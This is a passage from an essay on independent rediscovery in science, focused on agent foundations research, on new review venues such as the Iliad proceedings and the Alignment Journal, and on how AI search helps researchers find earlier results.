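The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent multiple discovery is the norm in science. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 cases of it. Two people or groups had made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, and four or more in 34. Merton added that scholars had independently arrived at this theory several times too.

Those figures show that rediscovery is common, but we can't calculate a rate from them because Merton and Barber collected only multiple discoveries. A survey that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom published in 1974 comes closer to a rate. Most of the academic scientists who answered said somebody else had published their results first at least once in their careers.

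Academics have also rediscovered published results. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, a now widely used method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out essentially the same method in about 1805, and it had been in print in his collected works since 1866. The physicist Richard Feynman and the computer designer Danny Hillis rederived results in population genetics that Motoo Kimura had already published. In 1988 J. V. Howard described a program that cooperates with its own copies, before Tennenholtz did.

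Given Merton's findings, a few independent rediscoveries don't show that a field is unusually careless, and a researcher who has an idea independently has done nothing wrong. Merton explained multiple discoveries largely by the knowledge that researchers share at a given time. That fits the case of Meacham and Dai, who reached nearly the same rule within months of each other. It explains less about an idea like Garrabrant's definition of ensuring, which came 38 years after effectivity functions.

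Frequent rediscovery also does not excuse anyone from citing earlier work after learning of it. Dai credited the economists' absent-minded driver problem about five weeks after first describing UDT, and Slepnev announced his own rediscovery to the whole forum. The papers on functional decision theory compare badly, because their authors' circle had known about Gauthier, Fisher and Spohn for years.

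Nobody has measured whether agent foundations rediscovers existing results more often than comparable academic fields do. To find out, someone would have to search for predecessors to a random sample of its results, then do the same for a field such as mathematical economics. The famous disputes are a poor sample because people chose them in response to complaints.

### What has changed by 2026

More of this research now involves people who already know the older literature. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), which Conitzer and Oesterheld presented at a leading AI conference, sets out a research agenda on the game theory of highly advanced AI agents. Both worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and they wrote the paper on bounded inductive rationality with Demski, formerly of MIRI. In their agenda, they start from game theory and ask where AI agents differ from the players it usually studies.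 This makes it much harder to miss what game theorists have already done.

The Iliad organisers also tried to supply the missing referees. The first issue of their proceedings contained nine papers from the 2024 conference and took more than eight months to appear. They randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often judged work outside their expertise. This is a serious flaw if one aim is to catch reinventions. For the second issue, they planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and to let anyone submit one.

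The Alignment Journal, which grew out of this experiment, began inviting papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its listed topics include agent foundations, decision theory, causal inference, information theory and social choice, which cover several of the fields where critics found predecessors. Its senior editors include Hadfield-Menell and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate. Conitzer, an expert on social choice, is on the advisory board, though advisers don't normally handle papers.

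The journal does not always require strict novelty. It accepts work that combines existing ideas or translates them for a new audience, if it is correct and gives readers some insight. An author who finds that a theorem is fifty years old can therefore still publish an account of why it matters for AI agents, and so has one less reason to present the result as new.

AI search has made the keyword problem much easier. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, researchers using GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open, which meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. An OpenAI executive's announcement suggested that the model had solved the problems itself, and Bloom publicly corrected him. GPT-5 had let the researchers find results without knowing what the discoverers had called them, which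 Slepnev and LaVictoire could not do in 2012.

A researcher can now describe a definition to an AI model in plain language and ask which fields already use it. Yudkowsky's claim that simple results are easier to reinvent than to look up was more plausible when looking one up meant guessing the right phrase and getting past a journal's paywall. AI has also made reinvention easier, because a model can derive a known theorem as easily as it can find one. Researchers who ask only for a proof may get a correct one without learning that the result is old.
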